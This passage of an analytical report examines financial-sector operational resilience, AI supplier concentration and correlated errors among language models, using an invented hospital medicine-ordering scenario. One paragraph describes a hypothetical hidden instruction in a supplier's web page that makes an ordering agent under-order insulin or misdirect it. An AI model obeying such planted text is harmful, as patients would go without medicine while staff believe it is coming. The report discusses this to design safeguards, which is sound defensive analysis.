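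Participants also had to decide whether to disconnect from the systems they shared with others. Disconnecting can stop an attack from spreading, but it also stops every further transaction, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted in *PRA thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025). The Bank and the PRA encouraged firms to find out whether they could keep a reduced connection open and how they would reconnect. They also warned that customers might have no substitute for a complex wholesale service if its provider went down for a long time.

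More than three years after the Committee set its tolerance, FIN. reported that participants were good at modelling scenarios and responding to them, but did not fully understand the tolerance or how a disruption could lead to financial instability. Participants were volunteers, so other firms may well have understood it less. The tolerance has little effect if the people deciding whether to disconnect haven't planned around it. Staff who would speak to customers first were sometimes unfamiliar with their own firm's contingency plans.

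### Criticisms and replies

One criticism is that duration is an incomplete measure of disruption. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform in 2018, the failures affected all of its branches and a significant proportion of its 5.2 million customers. A fault of the same length in one branch would have done much less harm. A tolerance for single incidents can also miss the combined effect of a series of minor ones, which the Bank of England accepts could threaten stability if it grew large enough.

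The main reply is that firms' own tolerances can include customers and values as well as time. The Committee's limit also covers only critical payments, so it reflects importance as well as lateness. But this reply depends on how "critical" is defined, and in 2023 Breeden and Mackinnon were still urging firms to identify their critical payments, pointing to an industry framework for doing so. Until firms agree on which payments are critical, two banks could both report meeting the deadline after completing quite different sets of payments.

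A second criticism is that firms set their own limits. A generous tolerance is cheaper to meet, and the firm doesn't bear all the harm if it is too generous. Mills seems to have had a similar concern about payment systems and other infrastructures. In the same speech she called on them to calibrate their tolerances faster, and PYMNTS's *BoE Urges UK Payment Firms to Upgrade Operational Resilience* quotes her asking for more engagement with the wider market and with users, who know better than the operator how long they can wait.

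The case for letting firms choose their own limits is that a supervisor can't know every service at every firm well enough to write thousands of limits. Boards are accountable for these choices, which supervisors can challenge, and for payments the Committee's limit gives everyone a public reference point. Other services have no such reference point, so the criticism is stronger there.

The most basic objection to the limit is that no operational incident had caused financial instability in the UK, so the Committee had no precedent for how long a disruption must last to cause it. The Committee would presumably reply that the limit marks the start of material economic harm, which comes well before instability. It would also be odd to wait for a disaster before deciding how to respond to one. The absence of past disasters may not be very reassuring either. In a May 2026 speech, Liz Oakes cited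 over 200 nationally significant cyber incidents in the UK in 2025, compared with 89 in 2024.

The end-of-day limit is a convention that fits what people know about payments, but no study has established that harm begins at that point. Stress tests give some evidence about whether firms can meet the limit, but much less about whether it is set at the right time, because participants are estimating the effects of an event none of them has experienced.

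### Services beyond payments

In March 2024 the Committee was considering tolerances for other vital services, but it does not appear to have set any by late 2026. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, a web page updated in July 2026, mentions a tolerance only for payments and settlement and states that future tests will look beyond that service.

The tests are therefore developing faster than the tolerances. The 2026 test, which began in April, covers disruption at a cloud provider and other outside suppliers, and the Bank plans to publish its findings in summer 2027. The 2027 test will include a scenario involving the most capable AI models, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Such tests can reveal weaknesses in lending or insurance, but without a tolerance for those services there is no agreed limit on how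 much disruption the public should accept.

AI agents are part of the reason for the new tests. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that recent incidents have shown how difficult it is to control both single agents and groups of them. UK Finance (2026), the banking trade body, noted that even a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, said its existing "frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (quoted in teiss, *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*).

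Tolerances may need less revision than other rules, because they limit harm to the public, whatever the cause. Fallback plans are most at risk, because they often assume that people can do the work by hand for a while after a computer failure. That becomes less realistic as agents take over jobs and staff forget how to do them.

### A draft tolerance for the ordering agents

In the invented ecosystem of 1,000 organisations with ordering agents, the vital service is the supply of food and medicines. A supervisor might follow the Committee and begin with the part where harm arrives fastest, which is probably critical medicines. A draft in the same form as the payments tolerance could read:

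*Hospitals and pharmacies should be able to place every order for a critical medicine by the end of the day it falls due, even in severe but plausible scenarios. If the orders may be wrong, they should hold them and keep patients supplied by other means until they have checked them.*

A payment comes with a due date, but an order for medicine doesn't, so the supervisor has to define one. A sensible choice is the day on which stock falls to the level that normally triggers an order. How long the order can then wait depends on how much stock is left and how long delivery takes. The figures below are invented:

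| | Stock left when the order falls due | Delivery time | Longest bearable delay | Longest bearable delay if demand rises by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | 4 days' normal use | 1 day | 3 days | 1 day 16 hours |
| Hospital | 2 days' normal use | 1 day | 1 day | 8 hours |

In ordinary conditions, the end-of-day limit is safe for both. But if the agents fail during a flu epidemic, when demand is 50% higher, the hospital's two days of stock last only 32 hours. Delivery takes 24 hours, so an order more than eight hours late leaves patients without the medicine. The supervisor could set a shorter limit for hospitals, or require them to order when they still have three days' stock, which would restore the full day's margin.

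The number also depends on how many organisations a shared alternative can serve. Suppose all 1,000 organisations buy from one wholesaler, whose staff can take 400 phone orders in an eight-hour day. If model provider A fails, its 400 customers can each place one order before the day ends. If the cloud company behind providers B and C fails, 500 organisations have to call, and 100 of them miss the deadline. The wholesaler could meet the tolerance by taking orders from hospitals and pharmacies first, but it would need to have agreed on this beforehand. Otherwise its staff might treat every customer alike, as some banks in the 2024 test assumed they had to.

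The second sentence of the draft covers agents that keep running but order the wrong things. A hidden instruction in a supplier's web page might make an agent order a tenth of the insulin a hospital needs, or send it to the wrong address. A wrong order placed on time would be worse than a late one, because staff would think the medicine was coming. While staff check the orders, the hospital could borrow stock from a neighbouring hospital, much as a bank can extend an overdraft while it checks payments. This works only if someone can quickly tell a corrupted order from a normal one, so the hospital needs a record of its usual orders that the agent can't alter.

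To defend the end-of-day limit, the supervisor would need to know how much stock hospitals and pharmacies hold, how quickly wholesalers deliver, and how many orders wholesalers can take by hand. Doctors would have to say which medicines are critical, which have substitutes, and what happens to a patient who goes without for eight hours or two days. Data from past epidemics could show how sharply demand rises. The supervisor would also need to know which organisations share a model or a cloud provider, because that determines how many would be phoning the wholesaler at once.

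Even with all of this, the supervisor would have to judge how much risk to patients is acceptable, and should say openly that this is a judgment. It could at least test whether the limit is achievable by asking a few volunteer hospitals and pharmacies to switch off their agents for a day, without warning the staff who place the orders, and count how many orders for critical medicines still reach the wholesaler by the evening.

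## Concentration: indicators of dependence on AI suppliers

To judge whether the wholesaler's phone lines could cope, the supervisor in the ordering example needs to know how many hospitals and pharmacies would lose their agents at the same time. That depends on how concentrated the agents' suppliers are. Financial authorities have begun trying to measure concentration in AI, and the most detailed guide is the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The Board coordinates national financial authorities, but its decisions don't bind them.

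### What supervisors collect now

In early 2025 the Board asked its members how they monitored AI in finance and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on how widely firms used AI, most often through questionnaires to the firms. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often. Credit and GDP figures come out every quarter, although lending changes far more slowly than the market for AI models.

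The questionnaires mostly covered how many AI applications a firm had and how many came from outside suppliers. Only a few authorities tried to find out which applications were critical, and the Board found little evidence that anyone was studying in depth how easily firms could replace a supplier. The surveys generally left out the AI suppliers themselves, many of which financial supervisors have no power over.

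The answers are also hard to compare. Some firms that bought a model and adapted it have reported it as a third-party model, while others have reported it as one they developed themselves. Many of the surveys are voluntary, so the firms that answer may differ from those that don't.

### The Board's indicators of dependence

The Financial Stability Board proposed a set of indicators and left each authority to choose the ones that suit its market. These four bear most directly on dependence:

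| Indicator | What a supervisor would look at | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Bought-in share | Share of firms' AI applications that come from outside suppliers | A tool that a bank builds on a rented model may count as its own |
| Critical services per supplier | Number of critical AI services that depend on one supplier, or on several closely connected ones | Firms usually decide for themselves what is critical |
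| Important institutions exposed | Number of systemically important firms whose critical operations use outside AI | The firms may all use the same supplier or all use different ones |
| Relative cost and performance | Prices and test results of widely used models | A similar model may still take months to adopt |

The first three are counts that a supervisor could get from firms. The fourth is meant to measure substitutability, on the reasoning that a customer has alternatives if several models cost about the same and perform about as well. The Board expected authorities to take it mainly from public sources such as leaderboards, which rank models by test results or users' votes.

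This shows whether alternatives exist, but not how long it takes to move to one. To switch, a hospital that has tuned its ordering agent to one model would have to rewrite the agent's instructions, check that it still uses the ordering software correctly, and test it before letting it order insulin. The Board's longer list includes estimates of the cost and time of switching, which are closer to what a supervisor needs. But those estimates have to come from customers, who can only guess if they have never tried to switch.

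The Board also pointed out that agents may be harder to replace than chatbots, because suppliers design them to connect to many of a firm's other tools. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, should make switching easier. A hospital with its own copy could keep using it even if the developer went out of business. But it would still need computers to run the model, and if it rented them from the same cloud company as everyone else, it would depend on that company.

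### One number for concentration

The usual way to summarise market shares is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use when they assess mergers. It is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' shares, in per cent:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index H is 10,000 (100²) when a single supplier has the whole market and close to zero when there are many tiny suppliers. Squaring the shares gives large suppliers more weight. The index is easier to read as an effective number of suppliers, 10,000 / H, which is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would give the same index.

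In the ordering example, model providers A to D have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, equivalent to 3.3 suppliers of equal size. B and C use the same cloud company, so counting by cloud company combines their shares. If A and D each use a separate cloud company, the cloud shares are 40, 50 and 10 per cent, and the index is 1,600 + 2,500 + 100 = 4,200, equivalent to 2.4 suppliers of equal size.

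If the model provider of a randomly chosen organisation fails, an average of 300 of the 1,000 organisations will lose their agents. This number is the index divided by 10. If the organisation's cloud company fails instead, the average is 420.

When two suppliers with percentage shares a and b depend on the same provider, the index rises by 2ab. A shared dependence between B and C adds 2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200, while one between C and D would add only 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. A supervisor with limited time should therefore look first for shared dependences among the largest suppliers.

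The result also depends on which organisations the supervisor counts. Suppose 50 of the organisations are hospitals, and 30 of them use D, 10 use A and 10 use B. Among hospitals the index is 3,600 + 400 + 400 = 4,400, and D is the largest supplier, although it is the smallest overall. A supervisor who looked only at the overall shares would probably give D the least attention.

### Dependence that customers can't see

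Most of the organisations in the example would not buy a model directly. They would buy ordering software with a model inside it. Suppose ten software companies each serve 100 organisations, and four of them build on provider A, three on B, two on C and one on D. If a supervisor asks the organisations to name their supplier, they will name the software company:

| What the organisations share | Largest supplier's share | Index | Effective number of suppliers |
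|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering software | 10% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Model provider | 40% | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| Cloud company | 50% | 4,200 | 2.4 |

The same 1,000 organisations appear to have ten suppliers or between two and three, depending on how far down the chain the supervisor looks.

The Financial Stability Board divides the supply chain for generative AI into chips, cloud computing, training data, models and applications, and considers chips the most concentrated. Chips are not necessarily the most urgent concern, because if the leading chip maker stopped production, the machines already in data centres would keep running and the shortage would develop over months. When a cloud company fails, its customers lose their service at once.

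Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a developer trains the model, one or more deployers adapt it, and a user uses it, but none of them has complete information. The user may not know about a weakness because companies keep it confidential, or because it arises only when their technologies interact.

In 2026, only 24 per cent of UK financial firms said they had deep knowledge of the AI systems they got from third parties, compared with 77 per cent for those they had built, and 81 per cent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). A supplier's assurance is a weak way to discover a shared dependence, since the supplier may not know which cloud company its own supplier's backup runs on.

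To find some of this dependence, the Board suggests measuring the share of firms' bought-in software that relies on AI. It also mentions research that infers dependence without surveying firms or investors. In a 2024 working paper, Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that trading volumes and price movements were associated with ChatGPT outages, which suggests that some investors were relying on it. Outages are harmful, but supervisors could at least record which services slow down each time a provider fails.

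### Measured concentration as of 2026

The UK has some of the best public figures, because the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have surveyed AI in finance every two years since 2022. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) reports that the three largest suppliers in each category made up 73 per cent of the cloud providers that firms named, 44 per cent of the model providers and 33 per cent of the data providers. The figure for models was 18 per cent in 2022.

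DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded to the 2026 survey and 105 completed it in full. The three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79 per cent of the relationships firms reported. The regulators warned that changes in who responded and what the survey covered limit comparisons with earlier years, so the rise from 73 per cent may not be real.

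Markets with the same top-three share can also differ widely in concentration. If the three largest cloud suppliers were equal in size and the rest of the market consisted of tiny firms, a combined share of 79 per cent would give an index of about 2,100. If one of the three had nearly all of that share, the index would be about 6,200. The effective number of suppliers could therefore be between 1.6 and 4.8. Publishing each supplier's share, even without names, would let readers calculate the index.

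The figures count each relationship equally, whether it covers a bank's entire payments platform or a small experiment. Weighting by importance doesn't fully solve this. Wraight reports that outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the systems that firms rated highly material in 2026, up from 35 per cent in 2024, while the share of all systems rated highly material fell from 16 to 7 per cent. Highly material systems from outside suppliers therefore fell from about 5.6 to 3.7 per cent of all systems. Their number must still have grown, because the total number of highly material systems rose. A supervisor who wants to know how much harm a failure could do should use the number of these systems rather than their share.

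The ten firms with the most AI systems accounted for 43 per cent of all systems in the survey, so sector-wide percentages partly reflect the purchasing decisions of a few large firms.

International figures suggest that many firms use several model providers. According to the Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 76 per cent of the financial firms surveyed used OpenAI, 57 per cent Google, 35 per cent Anthropic and 15 per cent DeepSeek. These add up to 183 per cent, so the average firm used at least 1.8 providers. The figures don't show how much firms use each provider, which a concentration index would require. A firm that uses OpenAI for customer letters and Google for coding has two providers but may have no backup for either task.

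The Cambridge survey also found that 63 per cent of firms had internal workflows built on external models. In the UK, third parties supplied 39 per cent of AI systems in 2026, but the survey result suggests that this figure understates dependence on model developers. Some of the other 61 per cent probably run on models that firms rent but count as their own.

### Supplier registers

A register of contracts can be more complete than a survey. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For services that support critical functions, firms must also record the important subcontractors and how difficult it would be to replace the supplier. A firm's suppliers, their subcontractors and the difficulty of replacement are among the things a supervisor most needs to know, though the difficulty recorded is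 the firm's own opinion.

The registers are confidential, but supervisors use them to decide which suppliers need direct oversight. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, none of them a specialist AI developer. It included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and the London Stock Exchange Group, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector*.

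A register of contracts can still miss dependence on AI suppliers. The Financial Stability Board noted that firms often use pre-trained models without a formal contract with the developer, for example by downloading an open-weight model. A model inside another company's software may appear in the register only if that company discloses it.

The UK chooses critical suppliers in a similar way. The Treasury designated four cloud and technology companies in July 2026 (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle) and five more companies in November (BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. Google and Microsoft sell AI models, but oversight covers specific services rather than a company's whole business, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

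In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee called for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). After the July designations, the committee said the government might need to consider specific AI firms as AI use grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026).

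Designation is a poor indicator of concentration, because it is binary and can come long after the dependence begins. OpenAI and Anthropic may be absent from the UK list because the Treasury thinks banks don't yet use their models for anything vital, or because it hasn't got round to them, so their absence doesn't show that few banks depend on them.

### Does concentration make an ecosystem fragile?

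Supervisors often treat the link between concentration and systemic risk as close to obvious. *AI and Financial Stability*, a presentation from the Board's secretariat, states that "Concentration amplifies systemic risk" (Oezcan, 2025). The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded more cautiously in 2021 that growing reliance on a small number of cloud and other providers could increase risks to stability if regulators didn't oversee the resilience of the providers' services more directly (HM Treasury, 2024). On that view, the suppliers' reliability matters as well as their number.

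The 2025 guide makes a similar point. The Financial Stability Board accepted that large outside suppliers can make firms more resilient, and that a firm with too many suppliers may struggle to manage them. It considers concentration dangerous when the services are critical and firms can't easily replace them.

A variation on the ordering example shows how much the answer depends on other things. Suppose each of the 1,000 organisations has to place one order a day. In one version, they all use a dependable supplier that is down for one day in 1,000. In the other, four suppliers have 250 customers each, and each supplier is down for ten days in 1,000. The table gives the expected number of missed orders over 1,000 days:

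| | One dependable supplier | Four weaker suppliers, independent failures | Four weaker suppliers, failing on the same days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Missed orders if nobody can order by phone | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Missed orders if the wholesaler takes 400 phone orders a day | 600 | about 60 | 6,000 |

The single supplier is ten times better if customers can't order by phone, because it fails a tenth as often. If they can, four independent suppliers are ten times better, even though each is less reliable. When one of the four fails, all 250 of its customers can order by phone, and the wholesaler runs out of capacity only on the rare days when two or more fail together. The single supplier fails only once, but 600 organisations can't get through that day.

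The last two columns have the same index, but the last has 100 times as many missed orders, so concentration alone is a poor measure of fragility. A supervisor also needs to know how often suppliers fail, whether they fail together, and how much work people can do by hand. Separate companies can fail together if they share a cloud or their models make the same mistakes.

The table also leaves out the risk that the single supplier goes bankrupt, loses a lawsuit or suffers a serious attack, any of which might put it out of service for weeks. Nobody can estimate the chance of that from its outage history, because its record of one bad day in 1,000 comes from ordinary times. This seems to me the best argument for worrying about concentration even when the dominant supplier is very good.

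### Room to switch

Switching can reduce the harm from a failure if the other suppliers have enough spare capacity. If provider A fails, its 400 customers need to move to B, C and D, which normally serve 600 between them and would have to handle two thirds more work. If those three have only 20 per cent spare capacity, they can take 120 of A's customers, and the other 280 have no agent. If D fails instead, the others need only 11 per cent more capacity to take all 100 of its customers.

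When a supplier with share s fails, the others need spare capacity of s / (1 − s) of their normal load to take all its customers. If they have 20 per cent spare capacity, they can replace a supplier with a share of up to one sixth, or about 17 per cent. Any market with fewer than six suppliers has at least one supplier above that share.

Customers who each have a tested backup can therefore still be unable to switch if they all try on the same morning. All 400 might truthfully report that they can switch providers within an hour, and a supervisor who added up the answers would conclude that A was easy to replace. Only the providers know how much spare capacity they have, and it changes with the time of day and with each new model. The surveys that the Board describes generally don't include the providers.

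### What a threshold could rest on

The US authorities' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. That threshold reflects concern about prices and competition, and has no connection to how long a hospital can go without placing an order. It would also be of little use as an alarm, because even a market with five equal suppliers has an index of 2,000.

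Past crises can't supply a threshold either, as they did for the credit-to-GDP gap, because AI suppliers have no comparable record of serious failures.

A more promising approach is to start from the tolerance and work backwards. In the ordering example, the tolerance requires every critical order to go through by the end of the day. To keep the sum simple, treat every organisation's order as critical. If a supplier with share s fails, the others can take on some of its customers, and the wholesaler can take phone orders from the rest. The tolerance holds as long as:

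s ≤ (p + r) / (1 + r)

Here p is the share of all organisations that can order by phone in a day, and r is the other suppliers' spare capacity as a share of their normal load. With p = 0.4 and r = 0.2, the largest safe share is 0.6 / 1.2, or 50 per cent. Provider A is below this limit, but the cloud company behind B and C is exactly at it. If that company failed, 100 of its 500 customers could switch to A or D and the other 400 could order by phone.

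A limit like this would at least be specific enough to dispute. A supplier could object with evidence that it had more spare capacity, or that fewer of its customers placed critical orders. The limit applies to the largest share at each layer of the supply chain, which is simpler than the index and more directly related to the harm. But it covers only one failure at a time and assumes that every customer has tested a backup and can switch the same day.

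The largest safe share would also change with the other suppliers' spare capacity. If that capacity fell from 20 to 10 per cent, the limit would drop to about 45 per cent, and the cloud company would breach it without gaining any customers. A supervisor who collected market shares once a year, as the most diligent authorities in the Board's survey did, would see no change in them.

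## Correlated failure: experiments on whether different models make the same mistakes

A backup can fail along with the main supplier because both rely on the same cloud company, or because their models make the same mistakes, which is harder to spot. If a hospital's ordering agent misreads a delivery note, an agent built on another supplier's model may misread it in the same way.

### The arithmetic of failing together

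Suppose the hospital has one agent that writes orders and another, on a different model, that checks them. Each gets 5 per cent of orders wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of orders. If their mistakes are correlated, the rate is:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between failures. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if two equally reliable agents always fail together. With ρ = 0.5, both agents are wrong on 2.6 per cent of orders. The first agent gets 500 of every 10,000 orders wrong, and the checker misses about 260 of those errors, compared with 25 if the failures were independent.

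A natural indicator is the ratio of observed joint failures to the number expected under independence, which here is 2.6 / 0.25, or about 10. A supervisor could calculate it by giving two agents the same tasks and counting mistakes. However, it depends heavily on how reliable the agents are, as this table shows for a correlation of 0.5:

| Each agent's failure rate | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, at correlation 0.5 | Ratio |
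|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 50 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 2.6% | 10 |
| 20% | 4% | 12% | 3 |
| 50% | 25% | 37.5% | 1.5 |

The ratio could rise from 10 to 50 simply because both agents had improved, so anyone who publishes it should also publish the failure rates.

### What models answer when both are wrong

The largest comparison of models' mistakes is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used two public leaderboards and a set of job applications:

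| Dataset | Models | Pairs of models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 60,726 | 12,032 multiple-choice questions |
| Helm leaderboard (Stanford) | 71 | 2,485 | 14,042 multiple-choice questions |
| Job applications | 20 | 190 | 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job |

When two models on the Helm leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, averaged over all pairs of models. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, the average was 42 per cent.

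Helm's questions have three wrong options each, so two models guessing at random among them would agree a third of the time. Most HuggingFace questions have ten options, and the chance rate is about 13 per cent. The usual correction for chance divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). This gives 0.40 for Helm and 0.34 for HuggingFace, so the two leaderboards are closer than the raw figures suggest.

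It is tempting to read the 60 per cent as a correlation of 0.6. But it covers only the questions that both models got wrong, and says nothing about how often that happens. Take two invented pairs of models, where every model gets 200 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong:

| | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Agreement when both are wrong | Correlation of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair X | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 |
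| Pair Y | 200 | 67 | 33% | 1 |

The models in pair X fail together exactly as often as independent models would, while those in pair Y always fail together but pick their wrong answers at random. The correlation between failures matters to a hospital that keeps a second agent as a backup, because any wrong order is bad. If the hospital uses the second agent as a checker instead, it also matters whether the wrong answers match, because two different answers would alert the staff.

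Kim and colleagues then looked at what predicts agreement on wrong answers. Models from the same developer agreed more often, by 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. So buying from two companies may add little diversity if both sell highly accurate models. Some pairs were unexpectedly alike. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 per cent of Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer almost every time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

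The questions may partly explain the effect of accuracy. Good models get the easy ones right, so their remaining mistakes may cluster on questions with one especially plausible wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, even though some are closer to correct than others.

They also simulated hiring, with each firm using a model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewing the top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates, but the firms' rejections were clearly far from independent.

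### Allowing for tempting wrong answers

Later measures are designed to distinguish weaknesses that models share from questions with tempting wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a similarity measure called CAPA. It adjusts for the two models' accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probability each model gives to each option. They too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

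CAPA also counts agreement on right answers, which is less useful for judging a backup model. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) therefore measured wrong-answer agreement by dividing the number of cases where both models gave the same wrong answer by the number where at least one was wrong.

Suppose two models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. Both are wrong on 120 questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 80 of those. At least one is wrong on 200 + 200 − 120 = 280 questions, so the agreement is 80/280, or 29 per cent. The measure used by Kim and colleagues gives 80/120, or 67 per cent.

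Tieman and Markou correct for chance agreement. If the two models failed independently, both would be wrong on 40 questions and at least one would be wrong on 360, a ratio of 11 per cent. They multiply this ratio by the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match, which they estimate from all the other models in the study. If that probability is one half, chance agreement is 5.6 per cent, and the corrected figure is (28.6 − 5.6) / (100 − 5.6), or 24 per cent.

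The researchers applied this to 38 models (703 pairs) on ten benchmarks, asking each question five times. They also looked for a way to predict shared failure without a set of marked questions. Each model wrote 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and the researchers measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' texts together, since texts with common patterns compress better. They then removed the part of the saving that came from using the same characters in similar proportions.

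Pairs of models whose texts had less in common also shared fewer failures. The average corrected agreement fell from 0.167 in the most similar group of pairs to 0.086 in the least similar. Similarity of meaning, a more obvious measure, barely predicted shared failures. A supervisor could compare texts without access to a model's internals, but the comparison predicts shared failures only weakly. After controlling for accuracy and meaning, the rank correlation was −0.216, which accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation.

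Their correction also has a drawback for a supervisor. If every model tends to give the same wrong answer, the other models' answers raise the chance baseline, so the measure discounts that part of the agreement. It is good at finding two models that are unusually alike, but a supervisor worried about a mistake shared by the whole ecosystem would also need the uncorrected figure.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, looked at confident mistakes. He compared GPT-4.1 from OpenAI with three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Among the questions that both GPT-4.1 and the Claude model got wrong, they often chose the same wrong option:

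| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

Ding calculated the chance rates from how often each model picked each letter when it was wrong. Chance probably doesn't explain the Haiku and Sonnet results, but it could explain the Opus result. The models also tended to repeat these mistakes. When Ding asked the questions again, GPT-4.1 gave its usual answer about 85 per cent of the time, and the Claude models about 78 per cent. On six of the 46 questions, all four models were wrong. On at least one of those six, they all chose the same option, so the answer key may be wrong.

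Multiple-choice tests can also create patterns unrelated to knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) rotated the answer options for 24 models and found that the largest shared pattern beyond overall skill followed the letter rather than the answer. That pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Ding's chance rates, unlike the simple one-in-three baseline, allow for preferences for particular letters.

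### How many independent opinions a panel is worth

Some companies use a panel of several models and take a majority vote. Researchers can use these panels to test directly whether the models' errors are correlated, by recording whether each model is right or wrong on the same items.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

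Kohli turned the correlation into a number of independent votes with a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With nine models and a correlation (ρ) of 0.391, Kohli's panel is worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding models at the same correlation barely helps, because the panel can never be worth more than 1/ρ, or about 2.6 votes. Nagaraj and Lee found a similar floor for losses in a fleet of agents that runs on one model, but the models in Kohli's panel came from seven developers. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of items, and its best member on 71.8 per cent.

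Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made the errors slightly more correlated.

Studies of other tasks suggest the same. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, used 21 configurations of AI models as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers ten open-weight models that judged other models' answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates.

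| Source | Opinions counted | Average correlation | Independent opinions they are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | about 0.2 | 3.5 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |

In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Using judges from different developers therefore lowers the correlation, but most of it remains.

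*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 among the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The paper contrasts this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. When an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, so part of any such correlation comes from the events themselves, and a fair comparison would need people and models to answer the same questions.

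Correlated numerical errors could cause the wholesaler in the ordering example to run out of a medicine even if no single order looked strange. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents estimates its organisation's needs with a typical error of 10 per cent. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and total orders are typically off by about 0.3 per cent. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.59, the total is typically off by nearly 8 per cent.

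### Why shared mistakes look like confirmation

Agreement between two agents is weaker evidence that they are right when their mistakes are correlated. Suppose the hospital's two agents, each wrong 5 per cent of the time, propose the same order. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the order is wrong is at most 0.3 per cent. If the correlation is 0.5 and they always make the same mistake when both are wrong, the chance is 2.8 per cent. Agreement then only roughly halves the risk, though the staff may believe it almost removes it.

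*Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian AI research organisation Gradient Institute, describes a problem in which "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration". The explainer contains no new data, but Kohli's results fit this description well. The nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1 per cent of those, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected if their errors were independent. An alarm based on disagreement would have missed all of these errors.

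Asking one model the same question repeatedly is no safer. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a science question at least 80 per cent of the time, that answer was wrong in 48 per cent of cases.

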